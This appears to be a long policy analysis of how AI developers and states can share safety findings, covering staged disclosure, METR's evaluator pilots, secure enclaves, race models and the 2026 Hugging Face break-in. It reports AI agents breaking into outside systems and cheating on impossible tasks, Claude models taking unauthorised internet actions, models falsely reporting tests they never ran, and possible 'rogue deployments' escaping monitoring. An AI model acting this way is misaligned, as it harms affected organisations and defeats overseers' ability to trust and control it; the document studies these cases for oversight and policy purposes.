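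States may also have less time than the engineering estimates suggest. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an agreement between two countries to pause frontier AI. The agreement can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter secret development costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project would need less time each year to reach the frozen frontier. A project that would take 12 months today would take only 3 months in two years if its computing power doubled annually, leaving the other country much less time to respond. In Gan's calibration, verified safety research by both countries extends the agreement to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. If states declared a pause and then took five years to build the monitoring system, the agreement would probably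 collapse before the system was ready.

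## Can a company share a finding and keep the method to itself?

Some tools that might let states check each other's AI claims could also help a company share a safety finding without revealing how it builds its models. Often a simpler approach is enough, and the company can start by deciding how much of the finding to release.

### From a warning to the full method

In the grader fault, a company's training rewards a model for reporting tests it never ran. The company could tell others about the fault in at least five ways.

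| What the company releases | What another developer can do | What a competitor learns |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that models graded on written reports may invent tests | Look for the fault in its own training | That this kind of training exists, and that the company probably uses it |
| A test, in the form of instructions for comparing reports with logs | Build its own version and measure the fault | Which behaviour the company monitors |
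| A tool, meaning working software with sample jobs | Measure the fault the same day | How the company's engineers set up jobs and record what a model does |
| Data, such as transcripts of false reports with the grader's scores | Train a detector and study how the fault develops | Which tasks the company trains on, how well its models do them and roughly what the grader rewards |
| The full training method, with the repair | Copy the repair | How to run the whole training step |

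The order isn't fixed, because a tool that comes with invented jobs can reveal less than a written test that describes real ones. The company can also make the data much safer to release by training the fault into a small open model and publishing that model's transcripts instead of its own model's.

The warning's share of the benefit depends on what is holding other developers back. Suppose a developer with the same fault would take 60 days to notice it, 10 to build a test and 20 to find a repair. A good warning saves the first 60 days and the tool saves the next 10. The method saves the last 20 but also reveals the training step. If every developer already suspects the fault and none can fix it, the warning saves almost no time and only the method would help.

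### Publishing in stages

The company can release its work in stages. It could warn other developers at once, publish the tool after repairing its own models, and publish the method a year later, when competitors will probably have found something similar. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give its maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish the details.

An AI company may delay publishing the full account of a finding to protect users from attackers or to protect its lead over competitors. The first reason no longer applies once users have the fix, but a company protecting its lead can always find a reason to wait longer. A company that promises to publish later could also revise its account in the meantime to make itself look better. To let readers check for such changes, it could publish a cryptographic commitment to the full account, such as a hash, along with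 the initial warning, though this wouldn't force it to release the account.

### Pooling reports through an intermediary

Companies could also send their findings to an organisation they all trust, which would combine them and remove the companies' names, much as airlines pool safety data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tried something similar in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's raw reasoning, and gave it private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, asked which non-public facts it could disclose, and then wrote a public report that no company could veto.

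METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could have made such a deployment very hard to stop. The public learned this about the industry without any company having to admit it alone.

The companies could redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned these changes only when it thought the missing facts were highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also withdraw without announcement, so readers can't tell whether another one joined and then left. METR acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims and that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions.

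Anonymity is also hard to provide in such a small industry. Suppose *n* companies measure how often their models report tests they never ran, and the intermediary tells them only the average, *m*. A company with a rate of *x* can work out the average for the others:

$$\frac{nm - x}{n - 1}$$

If four companies average 11 per cent, a company with a rate of 2 per cent can work out that the other three average 14 per cent, but not which of them is worst. With only two companies, each would know the other's rate exactly. Written details can reveal more. If only one company is known to train on long programming jobs, for example, a mention of such jobs could identify it. The intermediary could disguise a warning by sending a list of ten checks on graders, only one of which comes from a real fault.

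The companies also have to trust the intermediary not to leak. METR (2026) says it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only researchers evaluating a model can see its answers. METR also warns staff against confirming that they lack access to a model, since a few such denials could reveal which one they do have.

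### Releasing a test without the model

A company can publish testing software without publishing its model or its results. Other developers can then run the software on their own computers without telling the company what they find. In this way, they can adopt OpenAI's measure of how far a model does whatever its grader rewards.

Public tests become less useful over time, though, because developers can end up training on the questions, perhaps by accident if these appear in text collected from the internet. For the grader fault, the company could publish the software that compares reports with logs and let each developer write its own programming jobs. The test would then stay useful for longer, but the results wouldn't be comparable, because one developer might find false reports in 2 per cent of easy jobs and another in 10 per cent of hard ones.

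To compare companies' secret models fairly, a tester has to ask each model the same secret questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) analyses the conflict between what each side needs to know and what the other wants to keep private. Ordinarily one side has to give up some privacy, because either the tester sends its questions to the company's servers or the company hands over its weights.

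### Testing inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave can protect both sides because it keeps data encrypted in the computer's memory, where even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read it. A typical test would have four steps:

1. The company and the tester agree on the program that will run the test, and both inspect it.
2. The company encrypts its weights, and the tester encrypts its questions.
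3. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the program it has loaded. Each side checks this before sending its decryption key to the enclave.
4. The enclave decrypts the weights and questions, runs the test and releases only the results that both sides agreed to release.

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small, early pilot of this approach. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for using private data, worked with staff from Anthropic and the British institute. Anthropic supplied an open-source model as a stand-in for its own, and the institute hosted a set of biology questions called CAMEL-bio. They ran the test in the enclave of an Nvidia H100 chip. Anyone could already download the model, so Anthropic didn't have to trust the enclave with anything valuable.

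Google DeepMind later took that step with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports a test with private prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark for hazardous answers, again on an H100. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing AI companies, used unreleased prompts from the benchmark's makers, and that Singapore's AI safety institute then used its own. Neither tester could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses. The partners believe this was the first time anyone had used an enclave to keep secret both a frontier-class company model and another organisation's test.

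The main result is that two outside organisations could test a company's real model on these terms. This provides little evidence about how safe Gemini is. The secrecy also makes problems harder to fix, because a company that can't see the responses doesn't know what to repair unless the tester tells it.

Larger models will be harder to test this way. The weights alone of a trillion-weight model, at two bytes each, would fill the memory of 25 H100s, and the links between the chips would need protection too. The Gemini test also ran on Google's own cloud, so the testers relied on the chips to hide their questions from Google, which had physical access to the machines. In 2025, researchers with physical access to Intel and AMD machines extracted secret keys from the machines' enclaves using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

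Enclaves could also let customers check that the model answering them is the one that passed an audit. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that an auditor run a benchmark in an enclave and publish the signed result in a public register. The American standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' data, and expects the work to inform voluntary standards.

For the grader fault, an outside tester could put secret programming jobs into the enclave and learn how often the model's reports were false. Finding the cause this way would be much harder. The tester could write a program to inspect the company's training records, but would need to suspect the grader already to know what the program should look for.

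### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator can explore the company before deciding what to ask. For example, an evaluator who could read the grader's instructions might notice that the grader never saw the log. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to report incidents, check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models.

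Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, about a month after Amodei's commitment, that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. Six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access to internal tools is close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* ("Anthropic gives six METR evaluators employee-level access, with no veto over their risk analysis"; 春夏冬, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reports that the company can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still require METR to remove some sensitive information.

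In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it doesn't publish some safety-relevant information because it could help malicious users or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Anthropic wants evaluators to act on the public's behalf by examining this material and publishing their evidence and conclusions. It is working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

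METR's earlier terms were weaker. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted their review but did neither.

Critics doubt that an evaluator on these terms can restrain a company. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks similar ties would probably disqualify an accountant from an audit.

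These objections are serious if embedded evaluators are supposed to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, but weaker if the aim is to get a warning out, because evaluators then need permission to speak more than power over the company. The need for permission also limits what they can share. If METR found the same grader fault at two companies, it would presumably need their consent before telling either about the other.

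### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most important test of this arrangement so far is METR's attempt to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR began the work before Amodei's September commitment and published the result on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

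METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence.

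| Question | What METR published | What readers can't see |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster is progress? | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| How much of the speed-up is due to AI? | Perhaps 80 per cent, with substantial uncertainty | Figures for each stage of training |
| Could it go further? | AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but staff saw "signs of life" | Details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models |
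| How does Anthropic divide its computing power between safety and capabilities? | No finding | The division itself, because Anthropic dropped the planned check partway through |

Bot Mutiny also reports that a team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also disclosed that it had a reason to soften its criticism of redactions, because such criticism could affect its future access to companies.

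Outsiders can examine part of the case. METR published an estimate, based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure might be lower because Anthropic's older scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

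A reader can conclude that a capable outside team saw a great deal of private data and came away believing in a large speed-up. The published figures alone justify less confidence, because they are compatible with almost no change. The reader also can't tell how strongly the private evidence favours a factor of two, and another expert might have interpreted it differently. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it.

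For someone who can't see the evidence, confidence in the conclusion depends on confidence in METR. Suppose a reader begins with even odds that progress has doubled in speed, and thinks METR would report a doubling 80 per cent of the time if it were real and 20 per cent of the time if it weren't. After the report, the chance of a real doubling is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8$$

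The hidden evidence might be overwhelming or rather thin, and the reader's answer would still be 80 per cent.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if the report would not have been released otherwise. He endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would give lawmakers the evidence without necessarily revealing it to competitors.

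The case also shows what an outsider with access can add. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more, a correction that no outsider could have made from the public text.

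METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

This finding was unusually hard to separate from its method because it was about how fast Anthropic's capabilities were improving, so any detailed evidence was likely to interest a competitor. An evaluator reporting the grader fault could leave out the scoring formula, the tasks and the computing power and still give other developers something to check.

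### Whether anyone can repeat the work

Scientists normally trust a result more when somebody else has repeated it, and outsiders can't repeat a result published without its method. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, makes a strong case for publishing the evidence. She accepts that outside scientists have to trust evaluators not to lie, but she doesn't think they should also have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish only verdicts, a company could hire a friendly evaluator and few people would notice.

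Cotra also thinks competitors need the details. Researchers at AI companies tell her that they read one another's public reports to learn how to train and monitor models, but that the reports are rarely specific enough. She wants companies to be able to test whether a safety practice works on their own systems. She concedes that complete openness is impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, for example, explained its methods but did not include its prompts or code.

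One reply is that a trusted party can repeat the work in private. For the grader fault, the company could let an outside team compare the old and repaired graders on a small model. The team would publish how much false reports fell and keep the training method secret. Private reviewers have already caught errors. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish its conclusion, and agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence.

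Private reviewers can also judge whether a company has redacted too much. METR read Anthropic's sabotage risk report with and without its redactions and found them justified on balance (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

One private reviewer is still a single point of failure. If two teams would each approve a false result one time in five, and their mistakes are independent, both would approve it 4 per cent of the time. If they share the same assumptions, the figure could be close to 20 per cent, and the second team would add little. Teams that share friends and an office are probably less independent than they appear. Reviewers also need to come back to check that the company has fixed the flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched the ones affecting its live systems,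 but according to Bot Mutiny, METR has not verified this.

Repeating an experiment privately can establish that a repair worked at the company that invented it, but not whether it would work at another company with a different grader. A trusted team could try the repair on several companies' systems and publish only how often it succeeded. But every company would have to agree, and the team would know more about training frontier models than any one of them, which would make it an obvious target for spies.

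## Do competitors share, and does sharing lower the risk?

A company that can share a safety finding without revealing its methods may still prefer not to. If it does share, the developers who receive the finding may become safer, or they may use the extra safety to move faster. Formal models of technology races help explain when each outcome is likely. The record of what AI companies have done is short, and most of it dates from 2025 and 2026.

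### What rivals know about one another

Some kinds of openness could make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ, and then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

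A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The enmity *e* runs from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when losing is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

In one version of the model, every team knows every other team's capability. The second-placed team is behind the leader by Δ, so it could win only by setting its safety level more than Δ below the leader's. Winning that way would be worth at most *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level, while losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore stays out of a reckless contest as long as

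$$s - \Delta \le s(1-e), \quad \text{or} \quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader takes as many precautions as this allows. If enmity is 1 and its lead is 0.3, it sets its safety level at 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, it can set its safety level at 0.6 with the same lead.

Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with two others, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which nobody knows anything. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

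| Teams | µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable they are. A team that doesn't know whether it is weak takes moderate precautions, but one that learns it is weak has to take more risk to have any chance of winning. Full openness is sometimes safer than each team knowing only its own capability, as in the third row, where the teams are less hostile.

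A later model is more favourable to openness. In *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, Trager (2024) finds that two states compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut their precautions sharply when they learn they are close. On balance, public information about capability is less risky than private information unless the race is very decisive, meaning that a small advantage in performance greatly improves a state's chance of winning. The 2013 model's race is as decisive as possible because the highest score always wins, which probably explains much of the difference.

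Accurate information can also correct a state's overestimate of its rival, which may otherwise lead it to invest too much in capability and too little in safety. Physicists on the American atomic bomb project feared that Germany was ahead of them, when it was far behind.

Neither model is conclusive about how AI companies behave, because these companies release new systems every few months instead of running one race to a single finish, and they know a fair amount about each other from public tests. But the models do identify a risk of openness besides theft. If a company truthfully announces that it is close behind, the leader could respond by dropping some of its tests.

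### Why a safety method is different

Sharing a safety method doesn't have to tell anyone how capable the sharer is. It makes precautions cheaper, and a small change to the 2013 model can represent this. If precautions cost a team only a fraction *k* as much speed as before, its score becomes

$$c - ks = k\left(\frac{c}{k} - s\right)$$

The factor outside the bracket doesn't affect who wins, so halving how much a given level of safety slows a team has the same effect as doubling µ. For two teams with enmity 1 and µ = 1, this means moving from the table's first row to its second. The chance of disaster falls from 67 to 42 per cent if both teams know both capabilities, and from 50 per cent to zero if they know neither. Armstrong and colleagues find that a higher µ lowers the risk whatever the teams know.

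Real findings often make safety easier and also give competitors information about capabilities. The test for the grader fault would make precautions easier and reveal almost nothing about how strong its maker's models are, while METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models is almost entirely information about capability. The repaired training method would make safety easier but also help a follower catch up. If it halved the burden of safety but also cut the leader's lead from 0.6 to 0.3, the two changes would cancel out and the leader would be exactly as careful as before.

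Sharing can also reduce enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could build trust by sharing discoveries or merging their projects, and they warn that secrecy about capabilities makes such agreements harder to reach. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) describe a bargain in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. When the rewards for being first are high, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too wide nor too narrow. Presumably, a laggard close behind has too good a chance of winning to give up, and one far behind poses too little threat for the leader to offer much in return for its restraint.

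What the leader shares matters a great deal in such a bargain. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies when states deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Help with capabilities could therefore lead it to take the risk sooner, whereas help with safety could reduce the danger when it does.

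### When safer technology invites more risk

Even a method that improves only safety can fail to reduce accidents. In 2021, Robert Trager and colleagues modelled developers who must balance safety against performance. Better safety knowledge makes any given level of performance less dangerous, but it also gives each developer a reason to aim for higher performance. Total risk can therefore fall, stay the same or rise.

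Suppose developers together take 50 risky steps a year, such as letting an AI agent work for days without supervision, and each step has a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a serious accident. The expected number of accidents is the number of steps, *N*, times the risk per step, *p*, or 0.1 a year. One developer then shares a method that halves *p*.

| Steps a year after sharing | Risk per step | Expected accidents a year |
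|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| 75 | 0.1% | 0.075 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.10 |
| 150 | 0.1% | 0.15 |

If sharing safety findings halves the risk per step but developers take twice as many steps, the expected number of accidents doesn't change. Sharing lowers that number only if the risk per step falls by a larger factor than the number of steps rises.

The developers in the third row still gain, because they get twice as much done for the same number of accidents. If 200 steps separate today's models from some much more dangerous level of capability, they can expect 0.2 accidents on the way there, down from 0.4 without the method. But they will also get there in two years instead of four. Someone who worries mainly about accidents along the way should welcome that trade, but someone who thinks the real danger begins on arrival, and that society needs the time to prepare, might well prefer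 that nobody had shared the method.

Other fields offer some evidence on how large the response is likely to be. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, enough to cancel out the lives it saved. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav later found that seat belt laws did reduce road deaths, and found no good evidence that belted drivers took more risks. AI developers could respond more strongly than drivers, however, because they compete with one another for customers.

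The response also depends on what is holding developers back. A safer method might let them double their steps if fear of an accident is the main limit, but not if they are short of chips. In August 2026, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) said that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold until there was more evidence of alignment. Anthropic paused outside cyber security tests of its unreleased models for several weeks that summer and, according to Reuters, resumed them after adding safeguards. In both cases, better safety methods would have let the company continue sooner. Some of the benefit of a shared method will therefore go into faster development, which is not necessarily bad, since safeguards are meant to make an activity safe enough to do.

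### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran internal safety tests on the other's models and published the results together. OpenAI (2025) called it the first major exercise of its kind between AI companies. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already on the market. Each company relaxed some of its models' external safeguards so the tests could run.

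OpenAI's tests covered four areas:

| Area | What OpenAI found about the Claude models |
|---|---|
| Obeying the developer's instructions over the user's | Slightly better than o3, and clearly better than OpenAI's other models |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Weaker than o3 and o4-mini overall |
| Not making up facts | Refused as many as 70 per cent of the questions, and were often wrong when they did answer |
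| Not scheming | Sonnet 4 and o3 did best; Opus 4 did worse with written reasoning than without it |

In one test, a model had to keep a password secret from a user who used tricks to extract it. Both Claude models and o3 scored perfectly on the standard set. In a separate example, Opus 4 recognized the trick in its written reasoning and said it would not give in, but then revealed the password while explaining that the user's message didn't match it.

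Anthropic's tests covered misuse, flattery, sabotage and self-preservation. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), Anthropic found no seriously misaligned model. OpenAI's o3 behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

The comparison has serious limits, most of which OpenAI pointed out itself. In the test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI gave Claude prompts that people had found by trying to fool OpenAI's own models. That favours Claude, which may have weaknesses nobody had looked for. In one of the jailbreak tests, part of Claude's apparent disadvantage came from mistakes by the automatic grader. The tests also put the models in deliberately difficult situations, so the scores don't show how often ordinary users would see the same behaviour.

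The exercise let each company learn how its products performed on a competitor's tests without having to expose an unreleased model or a training method. It is hard to find anything that changed because of it. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings mostly matched its existing research priorities. It pointed to improvements in GPT-5, but that model came out in early August, about three weeks before the results were published, and OpenAI didn't attribute any particular improvement to Anthropic's tests. OpenAI did say that some of Anthropic's scenarios were new to it, including ones about whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", and that common testing software would make the next round easier.

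METR's pilot in early 2026 was more ambitious, because it tested the most capable internal models of four companies. But METR is an outside party, so no company had to let a competitor examine its unreleased models.

Government testers have also worked together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Union, and its first joint test was of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with downloadable weights. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the work and found that small differences in how each team ran a test could change the score, which is useful to know before writing a safety threshold into an agreement.

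In a second exercise, led by Singapore, the institutes tested two open models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about five kinds of harm, and had both people and an AI model judge the answers. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. In a third exercise, they tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber attacks.

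The institutes wanted to improve their methods, not to rank models or approve them for release. They could cooperate easily on open models because no company had secrets at stake. The British and American tests that led OpenAI and Anthropic to strengthen their filters are better evidence that testing can change a product, but in those tests each company shared with a government, not with its competitor.

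### Keeping models' reasoning readable

In July 2025, about 40 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Today's models do much of their reasoning in written language before they answer, and this text sometimes reveals a plan to cheat or cause harm. A second model can read the text and flag the plan. The paper calls this a "fragile" opportunity because developers could easily lose it by accident. More reinforcement learning might make the text less like ordinary language. Training a model to produce harmless-looking reasoning might teach it to hide harmful reasoning, and new designs might reason in numbers that nobody can read.

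The paper asks developers to measure how readable their models' reasoning is, publish the results, and take them into account when deciding how to train and release a model. Competitors can agree on all of this without revealing how they train. It is harder to ask a company to give up a more capable design whose reasoning people can't read. If one company adopts such a design, its competitors will fall behind unless they do the same.

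Work on an agreement of that kind was under way in 2026. The letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, describes an effort to get companies to commit to preserving monitorability, including by limiting designs that nobody can monitor. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were lead authors of the 2025 paper and later joined OpenAI. According to the letter, Balesni coordinated the effort with OpenAI's board members and top executives and understood that senior people supported it.

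The effort had not produced a public agreement by the time of the letter, in October 2026. The letter says that the monitorability of frontier models is degrading, and mentions a drop in OpenAI's "Astra-class" models whose cause Korbak had helped to investigate. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who said that monitorability is "unfortunately trending in a negative direction". On 1 September, The Information had published an article, based on a leak, about a technique behind Astra that might make it harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues say that the article undermined their work on limits. One possible reason, based on the race models, is that a company that believes its competitor already has an unreadable but stronger design has less reason to hold back its own.

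### What a count of papers misses

Published safety research is a public good, so how much of it companies publish is one possible measure of their willingness to share. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory has estimated that only about 2 per cent of AI research papers are about safety. Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams counted 80 papers on safe AI development published by three leading companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, between January 2022 and July 2024, an average of a little under one a month for each company.

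Neither count measures whether anybody used the results. A paper that describes a failed repair in enough detail to save another developer a month counts the same as one that nobody reads. The counts also depend on what the researchers classify as safety, which is a problem when a project such as WebGPT could count as either alignment or capabilities research. And they leave out much of the sharing that happens outside papers, including private warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, evaluators' reports and the long safety documents that companies publish with new models.

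They also can't show what a company held back. A company could publish twice as many papers in a year while delaying the few that its competitors most needed. A better measure would be how often one developer changed something because of another's disclosure, and how long the change took. Nobody seems to keep such a record, but at least one case, which began with a blog post, is well documented.

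### Disclosure after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI told different people at different times about its models' break-in at Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | The public, from Hugging Face | An AI agent had broken into its systems |
| By 21 July | Hugging Face | OpenAI's models were responsible |
| By 21 July | The maker of a program OpenAI used | The models had found a flaw in its software |
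| 21 July | The public | A preliminary account from OpenAI |
| 28 and 29 July | The public | More details, and the names of the outside investigators |
| 26 August | The public | OpenAI's technical report, and a separate report by METR and Redwood Research |

OpenAI (2026) also briefed the safety committee of its board and said it would notify the owners of a few accounts that its models had used on other services. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the break-in, and METR and Redwood Research to study the models' behaviour. Its public statements don't mention a private warning to other AI developers.

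OpenAI's first account left many questions open, and within days AI executives were pressing for more information. Fortune (2026) reported that the company promised a technical report "for everyone" but gave no date. The report took five weeks to appear. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covered what the report contained and what OpenAI still hadn't disclosed.

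The August account includes lessons that other developers could apply without knowing how OpenAI trains its models. The test the models were taking had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the break-in, 93 per cent were among those 198. A developer can check its own tests for impossible tasks and reward a model for reporting that it is stuck. OpenAI also found that training had reinforced increasingly complex cheating, and published a graph of the rise. It calculated that the monitoring system it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

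OpenAI also admitted that one of its teams had noticed some of the forbidden activity in late May, about eight weeks before the public disclosure. When a related problem caused an outage in early July, the people leading the response didn't know what that team had seen or how much it mattered. Even with an agreement to share findings, companies can't pass on a warning that hasn't reached the right people in the company where it started.

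OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research only limited access. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explains that they received about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, nearly all from 7 to 13 July, and that OpenAI arranged conversations with staff. They took no payment. The agreement let them examine only the agents' behaviour during the attack, not OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage or the company's plans for repair. They didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. So they couldn't check the company's account of the missed warnings in May, although Greenblatt still calls the access an excellent precedent.

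In response to OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cyber security tests on 23 July for cases in which a model had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. It stopped all such tests the same day. By the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it had identified three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It published an account on 30 July.

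Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the problem in six. The earliest incident was in April. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed anything. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the incidents could easily have stayed hidden for much longer.

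This is the best evidence so far that sharing between competitors can reduce risk. Anthropic needed to know only that this kind of failure was possible, and it could then search the records it already had for failures of its own. It didn't need OpenAI's transcripts, its training method or even the technical report, which came out a month later. The warning was useful even though the two failures had different causes. OpenAI's models got out through an unknown software flaw, and Anthropic's through an open connection.

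OpenAI's warning also gave competitors some information about capabilities, because its first announcement revealed that it had an unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the 2013 model, news like that makes rivals more reckless. In this case, however, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it meant to release next, and Anthropic suspended tests. A few weeks of caution after a public scandal is weak evidence of how companies behave in a long race, but it does count against the idea that any news of a competitor's strength makes rivals speed up.

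The case is weaker evidence that companies will disclose faults nobody else can see. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and announced it five days before OpenAI did, so OpenAI could have kept only its own part in the incident secret. Anthropic's disclosure was more clearly voluntary, but it was also easier to make than it would have been a month earlier, because a competitor had just reported something worse.

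A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complains that Anthropic didn't fully explain which period, models and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could now confirm that there were no other incidents. After the three incidents came to light, the British AI Security Institute reported another on 4 August, in which a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges.

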